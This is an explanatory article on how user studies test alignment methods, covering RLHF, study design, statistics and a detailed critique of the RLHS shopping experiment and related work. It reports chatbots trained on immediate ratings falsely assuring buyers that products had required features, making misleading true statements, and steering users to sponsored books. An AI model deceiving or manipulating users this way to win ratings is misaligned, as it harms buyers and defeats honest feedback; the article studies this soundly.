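# User Studies as Evidence for AI Alignment Methods: Does a Model's Help Achieve What Users Want?

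## What alignment training optimises and how a user study tests it

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude get most of their abilities from huge collections of text, and then go through further training meant to make them useful to their users. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Its most widely used methods train on preferences. People, or other models in their place, compare answers and pick the better one, and training makes answers like the ones picked more likely. The assumption behind these methods is that the answers people prefer are the ones that help them.

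To test the assumption in a user study, researchers give people a goal and a model, then record whether the people reach the goal and how satisfied they are with the help. Someone can prefer one answer to another, enjoy the conversation and rate it five out of five without getting any closer to what they wanted, while someone else may complain about a curt reply that solved their problem. How often this happens has to be measured, and the result depends a good deal on how the researchers designed the study.

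### From a choice to a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, divides it into three stages: train a model that can follow instructions, collect preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. For a single prompt it goes like this:

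1. The language model writes two outputs.
2. An evaluator reads both and picks one.
3. After many such choices, developers train a reward model to predict the picks. It is usually another language model with an extra layer on top, and it turns a prompt and an output into a single number.
4. The language model writes fresh outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards outputs that score high, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

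A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the choices in step 2 with the number in step 3. Write *r(x, A)* for the reward of output A to prompt *x*. The probability that the evaluator prefers A to B is then, in the form that *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) uses,

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its rewards make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

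The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no predicted choice. The data therefore have no zero point, and a reward model can rank two bad answers perfectly without any information that both leave the user worse off than no answer would, unless giving no answer was one of the options compared. Most developers also discard how strong each preference was. Lambert describes the common practice as reducing graded ratings to "chosen" and "rejected". Meta used preference strength to train Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 when the gains shrank.

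An older worry is whether preferences can be reduced to a single number at all. A 1947 theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern justifies this if the preferences obey certain axioms, such as transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C). RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a companion to Lambert's text, acknowledges that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF. Preferences change while people are labelling, depend on framing, and have many dimensions. A reward model can still predict choices fairly well. But even if every axiom held, the number would describe what an evaluator likes when reading a text, and the evaluator is typically a paid worker who will never act on that text.

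Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model, as *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) explains. Its loss comes from the same Bradley–Terry formula, with the reward expressed in terms of how much more probable an output is under the model being trained than under the starting model. DPO therefore also misses whatever the choices in that data don't capture.

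RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on worked examples of instructions, and they use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a maths answer is right or whether code runs. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to measure. Developers can use automatic checks where they exist, so they rely on preferences for requests that nobody knows how to check. Those are also the requests where it is hardest to tell whether the user benefited.

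### Preference metrics

The same kind of choice is also used to evaluate finished models. In the simplest preference metric, people vote between two models' answers, and a model's win rate is the share of votes it wins against a given rival. Public leaderboards collect votes from anyone who visits. In the format Chatbot Arena set in 2023, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes, and the operators turn the votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model. On the chess-style scale these leaderboards use, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes.

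Two more metrics, reward model scores and model judgements, don't require people at the time of measurement. Reward models are used in training, but they can also score finished outputs. Developers often generate several answers, use the reward model to rank them and keep the top one. A model judge is a general language model prompted to choose the better of two outputs. Both methods are cheap and fast. Whether they, or simulated users, can replace participants is a separate question.

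All these metrics evaluate a text before anyone has used it. They are also relative, so a model with a 60% win rate could help users a lot, not help them at all, or harm them less than its rival does.

### Four measurements of the same help

Suppose a traveller's flight arrived five hours late, the airline owes compensation, and the traveller asks a model for help with the claim. Researchers could measure four things.

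- The quality of the output. A lawyer reads the draft letter and checks whether it cites the right rule, the right sum and the right deadline. The traveller plays no part in this.
- The traveller's stated preference. The traveller sees two drafts and picks one. A long, indignant letter may well beat a short one that gets the sum right.
- The satisfaction rating. After the chat the traveller scores the help from 1 to 5. The score takes in tone, speed and patience, and it normally comes before the airline has replied; a hindsight rating, which the traveller gives after the reply, may look quite different.
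- Goal completion. The money arrives or it does not. A study that cannot wait for an airline can have a grader compare the finished claim with a list of requirements that the researchers fixed beforehand.

Almost any combination of these can occur. The letter may be flawless, but the traveller may forget to add the booking number. Or the letter may be poor, but the traveller learns from it that compensation exists, rings the airline and gets paid. Whether a user achieves their goal depends on both the user and the model, so nobody can determine this by inspecting the text alone.

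*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) turned distinctions of this kind into a scheme for evaluating language models. An evaluation can look at the final output or the whole process, take a third party's view or the user's own, and score quality or preference (enjoyment and the like), which makes eight combinations. Ordinary benchmarks cover one of them, the quality of the output as judged by a third party.

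Lee and colleagues had people work with four language models of the time, two of which had been instruction-tuned, or trained to follow requests. In one experiment, 350 online workers spent half an hour on a crossword with a model to chat to. Users of the best-liked model, TextDavinci, rated its helpfulness at 3.14 out of 5, against 1.92 to 2.27 for the other three. Yet they filled in significantly more correct letters on only one of the five puzzles, and on another puzzle users of both instruction-tuned models did worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that users mistook fluent, confident misinformation for help. This is plausible, but 350 people across four models and five puzzles makes about 17 per combination, far too few to rule out a real benefit on the puzzles where none showed up. Averaged over all five puzzles, TextDavinci's users did get the most letters right, 63% against 47% to 56%,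 so the ratings correctly identified the best model overall but gave little indication of which puzzles it helped with.

Usability researchers separated these measurements long before chatbots. An international standard they use, ISO 9241-11, splits usability into effectiveness (whether people get the task right), efficiency (how much time it takes) and satisfaction. Researchers disagreed about whether the three correlate. Nielsen and Levy compared 57 studies and found that in about three quarters of them, people preferred the system they performed best with. Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk argued in 2000 that researchers should not expect the three to correlate and should therefore measure each.

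For *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law (2007) requested the raw data for 386 suitable studies from 2003 to 2005 and received 73 usable sets. The average correlation was 0.247 between effectiveness and efficiency, 0.196 between efficiency and satisfaction, and 0.164 between effectiveness and satisfaction. A correlation of 0.164 means that satisfaction accounts for less than 3% of the variation in how well people did. In six of the studies, participants also said how well they thought they had done, and their answers correlated with actual results at 0.22 on average, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

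Hornbæk and Law offer a "half empty" and a "half full" reading of this. Some of the evidence supports the half-full reading. The correlation between effectiveness and satisfaction was positive in 86% of the studies, and where people named a favourite interface, they made errors on about 13% of tasks with it and 18% with the alternative, so preference is some evidence of results. *Usability and User Experience Design and Evaluation* (2021) also reports a competing result, a replication on a large set of industrial usability tests that found strong correlations. That replication, *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009), argues for a single underlying quality with an objective and a subjective side.

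Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each side measured. Hornbæk and Law point out that an earlier set of high correlations rested on simple measures and on ratings after every task, whereas most research asks each participant for a rating only once or twice. They also found that errors along the way, such as a wrong click, correlated with efficiency at 0.441, while errors in the finished result correlated with it at only 0.155. A user notices a wrong click and loses time to it, but a wrong sum in a compensation letter has no effect until the airline replies. Mistakes by language models are probably mostly of the second kind, which would make the weaker correlations the better guide here, although these 2007 findings don't come from studies of chatbots.

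A closer precedent is an experiment on advice from an AI. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients in photographed meals. A simulated AI recommended an answer and explained it either by listing the ingredients it had recognised (the "deductive" explanation) or by showing four similar meals (the "inductive" one). When asked to compare the two AIs, 63% of people preferred the one that listed ingredients, and 68% found it more helpful. But when the recommendation was wrong, people answered correctly only 48% of the time with the ingredients, compared with 63% with the similar meals. People therefore preferred the explanation that left them more exposed to the AI's mistakes, although they did about equally well with either one over all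 questions.

The preferences themselves were fragile. In the first experiment, people made their own decisions. When Buçinca and colleagues asked people in a companion experiment to predict the AI's decision instead, 62% preferred the similar meals. In a third, small study, 11 people thought aloud while making their own decisions, and 8 of them also preferred the similar meals. The explanations had hardly changed between studies, but what people were doing while they looked at them had. That should worry anyone who collects preferences from evaluators whose only job is to compare texts.

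### The effect of help

The important measure is the realised benefit, which is the difference that the model's help made. The rate of goal completion alone does not show this, even if it is 100%. If 60% of travellers with a model file a valid claim, perhaps 60% would have managed it with the airline's web form.

Statisticians define it with potential outcomes. For each person *i*, let *Yᵢ(1)* be the result with the model and *Yᵢ(0)* the result without it. The average treatment effect is

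$$\text{ATE} = E\big[\,Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\,\big]$$

Nobody can observe how the same traveller does on the same task both with and without the model, so a study needs a control group that works without it. Assigning people to the two groups at random spreads skill, patience and experience with airlines evenly between them on average, so the difference between the groups' mean results is an unbiased estimate of the model's effect. The estimate is biased if people choose for themselves whether to use the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials that measure how access to AI affects people's performance, gives the reason: early adopters tend to be more skilled and more motivated than everyone else.

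To find out what an alignment method contributes, researchers can give one group the model after preference training and a control group the same model before it. This comparison isolates the effect of the training but, like a win rate, it can't show whether either version is useful. To test that, researchers can add a third group with no model. Buçinca and colleagues included such a group, which showed that the simulated AI helped, since people answered 46% of the questions correctly on their own and 72% with its recommendations.

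### An online study from recruitment to analysis

Most research on chatbots and their users takes place online, with participants from platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. These participants are quick to recruit, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that they are unusually comfortable with technology. It recommends that researchers record participants' experience with AI and skill at the task before assigning them to groups, because the assignment may affect answers given afterwards.

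Researchers can assign participants a goal or let them bring their own. If everyone is assigned the same goal, such as claiming compensation for a particular flight, researchers can score them all against the same list. The drawback is that no participant has actually lost any money. People who bring their own goals care about the outcome and know their circumstances, but the study then has hundreds of different goals and no common answer key. In practice, researchers often end up asking participants whether the help was good, which is the measurement whose reliability is in question.

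Paying participants a bonus for a correct claim can restore some of the stake they lack in the result, because it gives them a reason to notice when the model has the sum wrong. A flat fee rewards whoever finishes fastest. Bonuses may, however, make participants more careful than they would be at home.

Some participants answer without reading the questions. To find them, Buçinca and colleagues used two check questions, one of which asked what colour the sky is, and removed 17 of 200 people from one experiment and 11 of 113 from the other. The guidelines accept such exclusions if the researchers fix the rule in advance, report the numbers and repeat the analysis with everyone included. However, a check placed after people have used the model can remove different sorts of people from the two groups.

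Participants should not know which model they have, because a famous name alone may raise the ratings. Hiding the name is easy when two models share one interface, but a control group with no model will know it has none. In that case, the guidelines recommend that researchers report this openly and at least keep graders from knowing which group produced each piece of work, by removing any sign of the group and shuffling the order. The guidelines also recommend giving both groups the same interface apart from the AI, so that a better layout is not mistaken for a better model.

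Participants in a control group can also cheat, often without meaning any harm. In another experiment, in 2022, Lee and colleagues told 342 workers not to use search engines during a quiz and showed a warning when someone switched browser tabs. More than a billion people now use AI, and a control participant who gets stuck can ask a chatbot on their phone without triggering such a warning. This cheating raises the control group's results and makes the model's help look less valuable than it is.

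Dropout biases results in a less visible way. Suppose each group starts with 100 people, and 60 would succeed with the model and 50 without it. If 20 of the people failing without the model give up, and the researchers analyse only those who finished, the control group's success rate is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. The model's real gain of 10 percentage points then looks like a loss of 2.5. The guidelines use a similar example but state that this sort of dropout inflates the AI's apparent effect, when it actually shrinks it. The usual remedy is to analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to and count a missing claim as a failed one.

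Before collecting data, the researchers should preregister the study by publishing a dated plan that names the main outcome, the exclusion rules and the analysis. Otherwise they may report chance results as findings. A study with 12 outcomes and 4 subgroups allows 48 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold a model with no effect would, on average, produce "significant" results in two or three of them. A team that measures both satisfaction and goal completion, then chooses which to headline after seeing the results, has a similar problem.

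The analysis can consist of just the difference between the groups and its confidence interval. The guidelines propose a fill-in sentence for reporting this result, with blanks for the population, the task, the kind of access, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period of study. These details rule out vague claims such as "the model helps people with legal problems". The guidelines are a proposal, and they acknowledge that no one has yet tested whether studies that follow them are more reliable.

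### How many people, and what counts as one

Small studies miss real effects and tend to exaggerate the ones they find. The standard plan is to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a stated size (the study's power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level. In the sample-size calculation, the 5% level corresponds to 1.96 and the 80% power to 0.84, both values from the standard normal distribution. The square of their sum is about 7.85.

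Say the researchers want to detect a rise in goal completion from 50% to 60%. The number of people per group is

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 385$$

For satisfaction, suppose that ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point and that a difference of 0.2 points is worth knowing about:

$$n = \frac{2 \times 7.85 \times 1^2}{0.2^2} \approx 392$$

So either question takes nearly 800 people in two groups, and a third group pushes the total towards 1,200. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 per group. For new claims about the effects of AI, the 2026 guidelines require *p* below 0.005 instead of 0.05, which raises the group sizes for the two questions to about 652 and 666. According to the guidelines, a study with 30 people per group has less than a 20% chance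 of detecting a moderate effect of 0.4 standard deviations. This is correct at their 0.005 threshold, where the chance is around 10%, but at the usual 0.05 threshold it would be about a third, which is still poor.

Researchers often try to save money by giving each person several tasks. Thirty-nine people with ten tasks each produce 390 results, and 390 looks like enough. It is not, because results from one person resemble each other. Someone who is good with forms will do well on most of the ten claims, and the tenth result adds little to the first nine. If *m* is the number of tasks per person and *ρ* the correlation between two results from the same person, the number of results a study needs grows by a factor of

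$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With ten tasks and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The 390 results are therefore equivalent to about 105 independent ones, and a study would need about 143 people per group to match the 385 in the first calculation. Repeating tasks still reduces the number of people needed, but by much less than it seems to.

Buçinca and colleagues made this mistake in the food experiment. They report that explanations of either kind raised accuracy from 68% to 74% (*p* = 0.02). The comparison involved 84 people who answered 24 questions each, but the test's 2,014 degrees of freedom show that it counted all 2,016 answers as separate observations. A correlation within persons of just 0.05 would raise the *p*-value to about 0.13. The effect of having recommendations at all is large enough to remain significant after such a correction. The comparison between the two explanations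 used one pair of results per person, so the problem doesn't affect the finding about preference and mistakes. The same problem occurs in RLHF. Ranking nine outputs to one prompt produces 36 pairs, and Lambert recounts that OpenAI's InstructGPT team found that treating these as 36 separate observations made its reward model overfit.

A second difficulty with repeated tasks is that people change as they go, and no correction factor removes this. In the quiz by Lee and colleagues, each person answered half the questions with a model and half without, which cancels differences in skill between people. But participants learned to use the model differently during the quiz, phrasing fewer of their prompts as questions and pasting in the answer options more often. What someone does on question eight depends on what the model did on questions one to seven, and this can be true even when they answer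 question eight alone. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this problem in any way.

Wang and Baiocchi propose to split the effect of help into parts. The immediate effect is what happens when a person first gets assistance. The habituation effect is the further change in people who have had the assistance all along. It can be helpful or harmful, since people may learn when to distrust the advice or may stop checking it. A third quantity is the difference between people who have just lost the assistance and people who never had it. To estimate these, Wang and Baiocchi would randomise when each person gains or loses access, and keep some people with the help, and some without it, throughout. This design needs more participants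 than a plain comparison of two groups. A study in which everyone uses a model once, for half an hour, can only estimate the immediate effect.

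## Shopping advice rated before and after the user learns the outcome

Someone who rates a chatbot's help at the end of a conversation is partly predicting how useful it will be. The traveller with the compensation claim has not yet heard from the airline, so a confident letter may raise the rating whether or not it works. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an alignment method to address this problem and tested it on shoppers. They trained one chatbot on feedback given before the buyer knew whether the product was suitable and another on feedback given afterwards, then had 200 people shop with one or the other. At the end of the conversation, the two chatbots received about equal ratings. Once people knew what they had bought, ratings of the first chatbot fell by more than a point on the five-point scale, while ratings of the second did not change.

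### A rating as a forecast

RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and its theory separates what users expect from what they get. Suppose the conversation ends at time *k* and the user then acts for *N* steps. The utility of what follows is

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

where *s* is the state of the world, *a* the user's action, *r* how good that step is for this user, and *γ* a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later steps. Write *EU(s, z)* for the average utility when the world is in state *s* and the user leaves the conversation in state of mind *z*. There are then two ways to value the conversation:

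$$V_{\text{foresight}} = E_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = E_{s \sim P^{W}}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

In the foresight value, *b* is the beliefs about the world that the user holds after the conversation. In the hindsight value, *P^W* is the prediction of a world model, here a language model that simulates what happens next. Both formulas rightly include the user's state of mind, because advice is meant to change what people do. In the foresight value, that state of mind, which the chatbot has just been influencing, also determines which world the user imagines acting in.

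Suppose a buyer needs an 8K television, but the only one the shop can offer her is 4K. A suitable purchase is worth +1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If she ends the conversation believing with probability *p* that the television is 8K, she expects 2*p* − 1 from buying it. A truthful chatbot brings *p* close to 0, so she buys nothing and expects 0. A chatbot that falsely promises 8K may bring *p* to 0.95, so she buys the television and expects 0.9. Feedback given at this point favours the false promise by 0.9. After delivery she learns that the purchase is worth −1, so feedback given then favours the truthful answer by 1.

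Training on early feedback rewards anything that raises *p*, and a model can raise *p* even when the shop doesn't stock the television the user wants. Liang and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

Exposing people to real bad purchases would be slow and ethically awkward, so RLHS simulates the outcome instead. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the chatbot's own model is the simulator, as long as the simulator doesn't see the conversation. If the simulator gives the television a 30% chance of having 8K, the purchase is worth 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4 on average, whatever the chatbot told the buyer. The chatbot can't change that estimate by what it says, but the estimate can still be wrong. If the simulator put the chance at 70%, the purchase would be valued at 0.4, and training would reward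 the chatbot for talking people into televisions without 8K.

How long should the simulation run? Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops after *N* steps, the estimated difference between two chatbots is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards between −1 and 1 and *γ* = 0.9, the bound is 6.3 after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50. The bound hardly matters in shopping, because nearly all of the result is clear once the parcel arrives. Career advice has effects over years, and a simulator would have to predict those years roughly correctly. The theory also assumes that evaluators correctly count the rewards received so far, which is hard for someone looking back on a career decision.

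### Training on simulated buyers

Neither chatbot was trained on human feedback. Liang and colleagues generated shops that showed three options in a category such as televisions, laptops or refrigerators. Each product had eight features, and its description could list a feature as present, list it as absent, or leave it unspecified. The chatbot's prompt included these descriptions, but the buyer saw only the prices, and in some scenarios not even those. The buyer had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution.

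Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, played the buyer, talking to the chatbot and then choosing one of the three products or none. To produce feedback, it visited two shops that offered the same choice but had different chatbot replies, and picked the shop with the more satisfactory service. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 such comparisons for each of the two much smaller models that served as chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each chatbot, they used 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

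In the arm called RLHF, Llama-3.1-70B picked a shop without learning whether its purchases met the requirement. In the RLHS arm it learned this first. The name "RLHF" is therefore a loose one, since both arms learned from AI feedback. Liang and colleagues defend it by citing earlier work in which AI and human feedback gave similar results. The comparison does isolate the timing of feedback, and that is what the theory is about, but it can't show what training on real people's early ratings would have done. (Evidence from other experiments that RLHF makes human evaluators err more often is in dispute, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report.)

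It is also not entirely clear how much of the hindsight was simulated. In the January 2025 version, Liang and colleagues say the system gives the buyer "ground truth information" about the purchase. In the current version, they say the world model simulates it. The researchers invented the products, so the correct answers were known, which is rarely true of advice. When the small chatbot model, a weaker simulator, simulated the outcomes itself, the buyers' average utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when Llama-3.1-70B did it.

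Those numbers come from the study's main outcome measure, the utility score:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the buyer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the required feature} \\ p_{\min}/p_{\text{paid}} & \text{if the product has it} \end{cases}$$

Here *p*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest price among the products that have the feature. If televisions at $1,200 and $1,500 both have 8K and the buyer wants the cheaper one, buying the first scores 1 and buying the second scores 1,200/1,500 = 0.8. A television without 8K scores −1 at any price. In scenarios where the buyer does not care about price, every suitable purchase scores 1.

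Declining to buy scores 0 whether or not a suitable product was on sale. A buyer who leaves because the chatbot truthfully reported that nothing fits gets the same score as one who leaves because it overlooked the right television. So an average of 0.43 doesn't mean that buyers got 43% of the benefit available to them, because nobody can score above 0 in a shop without a suitable product. The scoring also penalizes overcaution only lightly, since a chatbot that sent every customer away would average 0.

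For Llama-2-7B, the tests with simulated buyers gave these averages, with satisfaction ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Training algorithm | Feedback | Satisfaction rating | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After learning about the purchase | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After learning everything | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After learning about the purchase | 0.35 | 0.18 |
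| DPO | After learning everything | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Training on immediate feedback brought ratings close to the maximum, but buyers ended up worse off than if they had left the shop. This happened with both PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs a separate reward model, and DPO, which does not. In one test, none of the three televisions had 8K. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that two of them did, and the simulated buyer bought the cheaper of those two for $1,021. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none did, and the buyer left.

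Hindsight about the purchased product alone does not reveal cheaper alternatives, as Liang and colleagues illustrate with a dishwasher. The buyer needed adjustable racks and wanted the lowest price. Two models had such racks, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with hindsight called the $950 one "the only option". The buyer bought it and scored 770/950 = 0.81. Since the dishwasher did have adjustable racks, a buyer who learns only about that product sees no problem with the advice, and the feedback cannot correct the chatbot's failure to mention the $770 model.

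The effects of training extended beyond shopping. On HaluEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model can detect made-up content in a text, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on question answering was 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after RLHS. On summaries, the figures were 58%, 51% and 60%. The harm from immediate feedback is clearer here than the benefit from RLHS, and none of these scores is good for a yes-or-no task. The version that Liang and colleagues published at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026 adds simulated advice on restaurants and online courses, with similar conclusions.

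### Two hundred people in ten shops

Liang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B trained with DPO for the study with people. They drew 10 scenarios at random from their 1,200 test cases and assigned 20 people to each, 10 with the RLHF chatbot and 10 with the RLHS one. Each participant saw a list of products with hidden features and a requirement such as "must have 8K resolution". They could ask about the feature, ask about the price or go straight to a decision. Both questions had pre-generated replies. After buying something or declining, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

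Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, while people who had declined learned nothing new. Everyone rated the chatbot a second time, and this is the hindsight rating. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate is the share who returned it.

| Measure | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
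| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The most informative result is the first row, where there is almost no difference. The standard deviations of the immediate ratings were 0.94 and 1.05, so with 100 people per arm the approximate 95% interval for the difference is

$$0.05 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.94^2 + 1.05^2}{100}} \approx 0.05 \pm 0.28$$

or from −0.23 to 0.33. People may have liked the RLHF chatbot better by a third of a point, or the RLHS chatbot by almost a quarter. A study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.39 points or more, so the result doesn't show that the two chatbots were equally well liked. Nor does it show that people preferred the misleading one, although the theory and the simulations would lead one to expect that. On the five-point scale, the simulated buyers' 0.95 for the DPO chatbot corresponds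 to 4.9, far above the 3.74 that people gave, though the simulated figure comes from Llama-2-7B.

Still, the immediate ratings were little help in choosing between these two chatbots. A developer who relied on them might well have picked the one that left people worse off than if they had bought nothing.

The averages and standard deviations also allow a rough estimate of what participants bought. Assuming every suitable purchase scored 1, about 47% of participants in the RLHF condition bought an unsuitable product, 31% bought a suitable one and 22% bought nothing. For RLHS, the shares were about 6%, 49% and 45%. Some suitable purchases will have scored a little less than 1, but this changes the estimates only slightly. Most of the gain in utility therefore came from fewer unsuitable purchases, and a smaller part came from more suitable ones.

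Liang and colleagues also tested whether immediate ratings correlated with utility within each arm. They found a significant correlation for RLHS (*p* = 0.0005) and none for RLHF (*p* = 0.47). They call the RLHS correlation strong but report only the *p*-values. If the tests used 100 people per arm, the correlations were about 0.34 for RLHS and either 0.07 or −0.07 for RLHF. A correlation of 0.34 is moderate, though about twice the average of 0.164 that Hornbæk and Law found between effectiveness and satisfaction. If both correlations are positive, the difference between them is borderline significant.

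Part of the RLHS correlation between ratings and utility may come from what the shop stocks rather than from the quality of the help. When a truthful chatbot tells people that the shop has a suitable television, they buy it and get a utility close to 1, and when it tells them that the shop has none, they get 0. If the bad news makes people less satisfied, ratings will correlate with utility even though the chatbot helped equally well in both shops.

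The *p*-values for the main results are too small as well. For utility, Liang and colleagues report *p* = 4 × 10⁻⁸, which is what a *t*-test gives if all 200 people count as independent. But people in the same arm and scenario who asked the same question read the same prewritten reply, so each chatbot was tested on only ten scripts. The correction for repeated results from one person therefore applies here too, with ten people per script. If their utilities correlate at 0.3, the difference in utility falls from 5.6 standard errors to 2.9. The difference is probably still real, especially since RLHS came out ahead in most of the ten scenarios, but how well it would hold up in other shops is less certain than the *p*-value implies.

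### A shop where nobody can check

In eight of the ten scenarios, the RLHF chatbot's replies contained false information, while the RLHS chatbot's replies never did. Most people in the RLHF arm therefore received false information and couldn't see the relevant facts for themselves. They had no product page or reviews, and they couldn't ask "are you sure?" or try another shop. Real shoppers can do all of these things, and some would have caught the error before paying. But an open-ended conversation would also have given the chatbot more chances to mislead them.

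Participants also did not choose the requirement themselves, and it reduced a purchase to a single yes-or-no question. Someone buying a television for their own living room might find that 4K looks fine, or that the 8K set they asked for is too wide for the wall. Their hindsight rating would then depend on things that neither they nor the chatbot had mentioned.

The drop in satisfaction from 3.74 to 2.65 after participants learned the outcome is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers told participants that the product had to have a certain feature, then told them it lacked that feature and asked again how satisfied they were, so a drop was to be expected. If only the roughly 47% with unsuitable products changed their ratings, they lowered them by about 2.3 points on average. The regret rate has the same weakness, because returning a product that fails an "absolute requirement" is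 the right answer to the task. It also covers only buyers, and the chatbots influenced who became a buyer. Utility is the soundest of the three measures because it depends on what participants chose before they learned the outcome.

The study had no group that shopped without a chatbot. Never buying anything would score zero, and the RLHF chatbot clearly did worse than that, but people without help might have guessed and could have scored even lower. The study also had no group that used Llama-3-8B before its shopping training, so the human results alone can't show whether immediate feedback made the model worse or hindsight made it better.

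Recruitment was careful in some respects. Participants came from Prolific, lived in the United States and had approval rates of at least 95% over 100 or more earlier submissions. Each took part in only one scenario, received $1.10 for about five minutes and had to explain their ratings in two sentences. Liang and colleagues read all the explanations and removed people who gave no reasonable one, along with anyone who finished in under 90 seconds. They don't report how many people they removed, or whether whoever read the explanations knew which chatbot each person had used. Since people wrote the explanations after using the chatbots, these exclusions could have affected the two arms differently.

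A separate study with people supports the use of a simulated buyer. For each of 10 scenarios from the training data, Liang and colleagues had 30 people deal with two shops and choose the one they preferred. Llama-3.1-70B's choice matched the majority's in all 10 scenarios, and its purchase decisions matched people's 95% of the time. With only 10 scenarios, however, the true rate of agreement with the majority could still be around 70%. Majority voting also hides how divided people were, because a 16 to 14 split counts as much as a unanimous choice.

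Finally, the chatbots were small, even for the time the study first appeared. Both had the correct product descriptions in their prompts and learned to misreport them. It is an open question whether the same training would do this to a far more capable model that has also been trained to be honest.

### Purchases with something at stake

No independent team appears to have repeated the study with people. The closest follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), comes from largely the same group. It compared the shopping chatbots before and after training on immediate feedback, which the human study did not do. The researchers varied the information in the product descriptions about the feature the customer wanted and recorded how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had it. With training, false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5% of replies when the description left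 the feature out, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it listed the feature as absent.

*Machine Bullshit* also estimates what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to possible answers when asked directly about the feature. These estimates changed much less than the model's claims to customers, so the training seems mostly to have made its claims depend less on its beliefs. The paper also reports the buyer's losses by type of statement. Before training, an unsupported claim was associated with a loss of 0.58 in the buyer's utility, and a true but misleading statement with a loss of 0.49. After training, the losses were 0.53 and 0.89. Checking facts could therefore miss the most harmful statements, because they were literally true. However, these figures are only associations across conversations, and they come from the same models and artificial shop as the earlier results.

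In two preregistered experiments, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026) gave 2,012 regular e-book readers a book of their choice from a real catalogue. Participants chose using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people using the search page, which ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them.

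People rated the chatbots higher than the search page for satisfaction and overall experience. But they were no more confident that the book suited them, no more likely to expect to read it within a month, and no more likely to keep it when Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead. The offer is a better test than a rating of how much people value the book, because they give something up whichever way they choose. People didn't value the steered choices any less, which fits with the sponsored books being chosen at random, since they were probably about as good as the rest.

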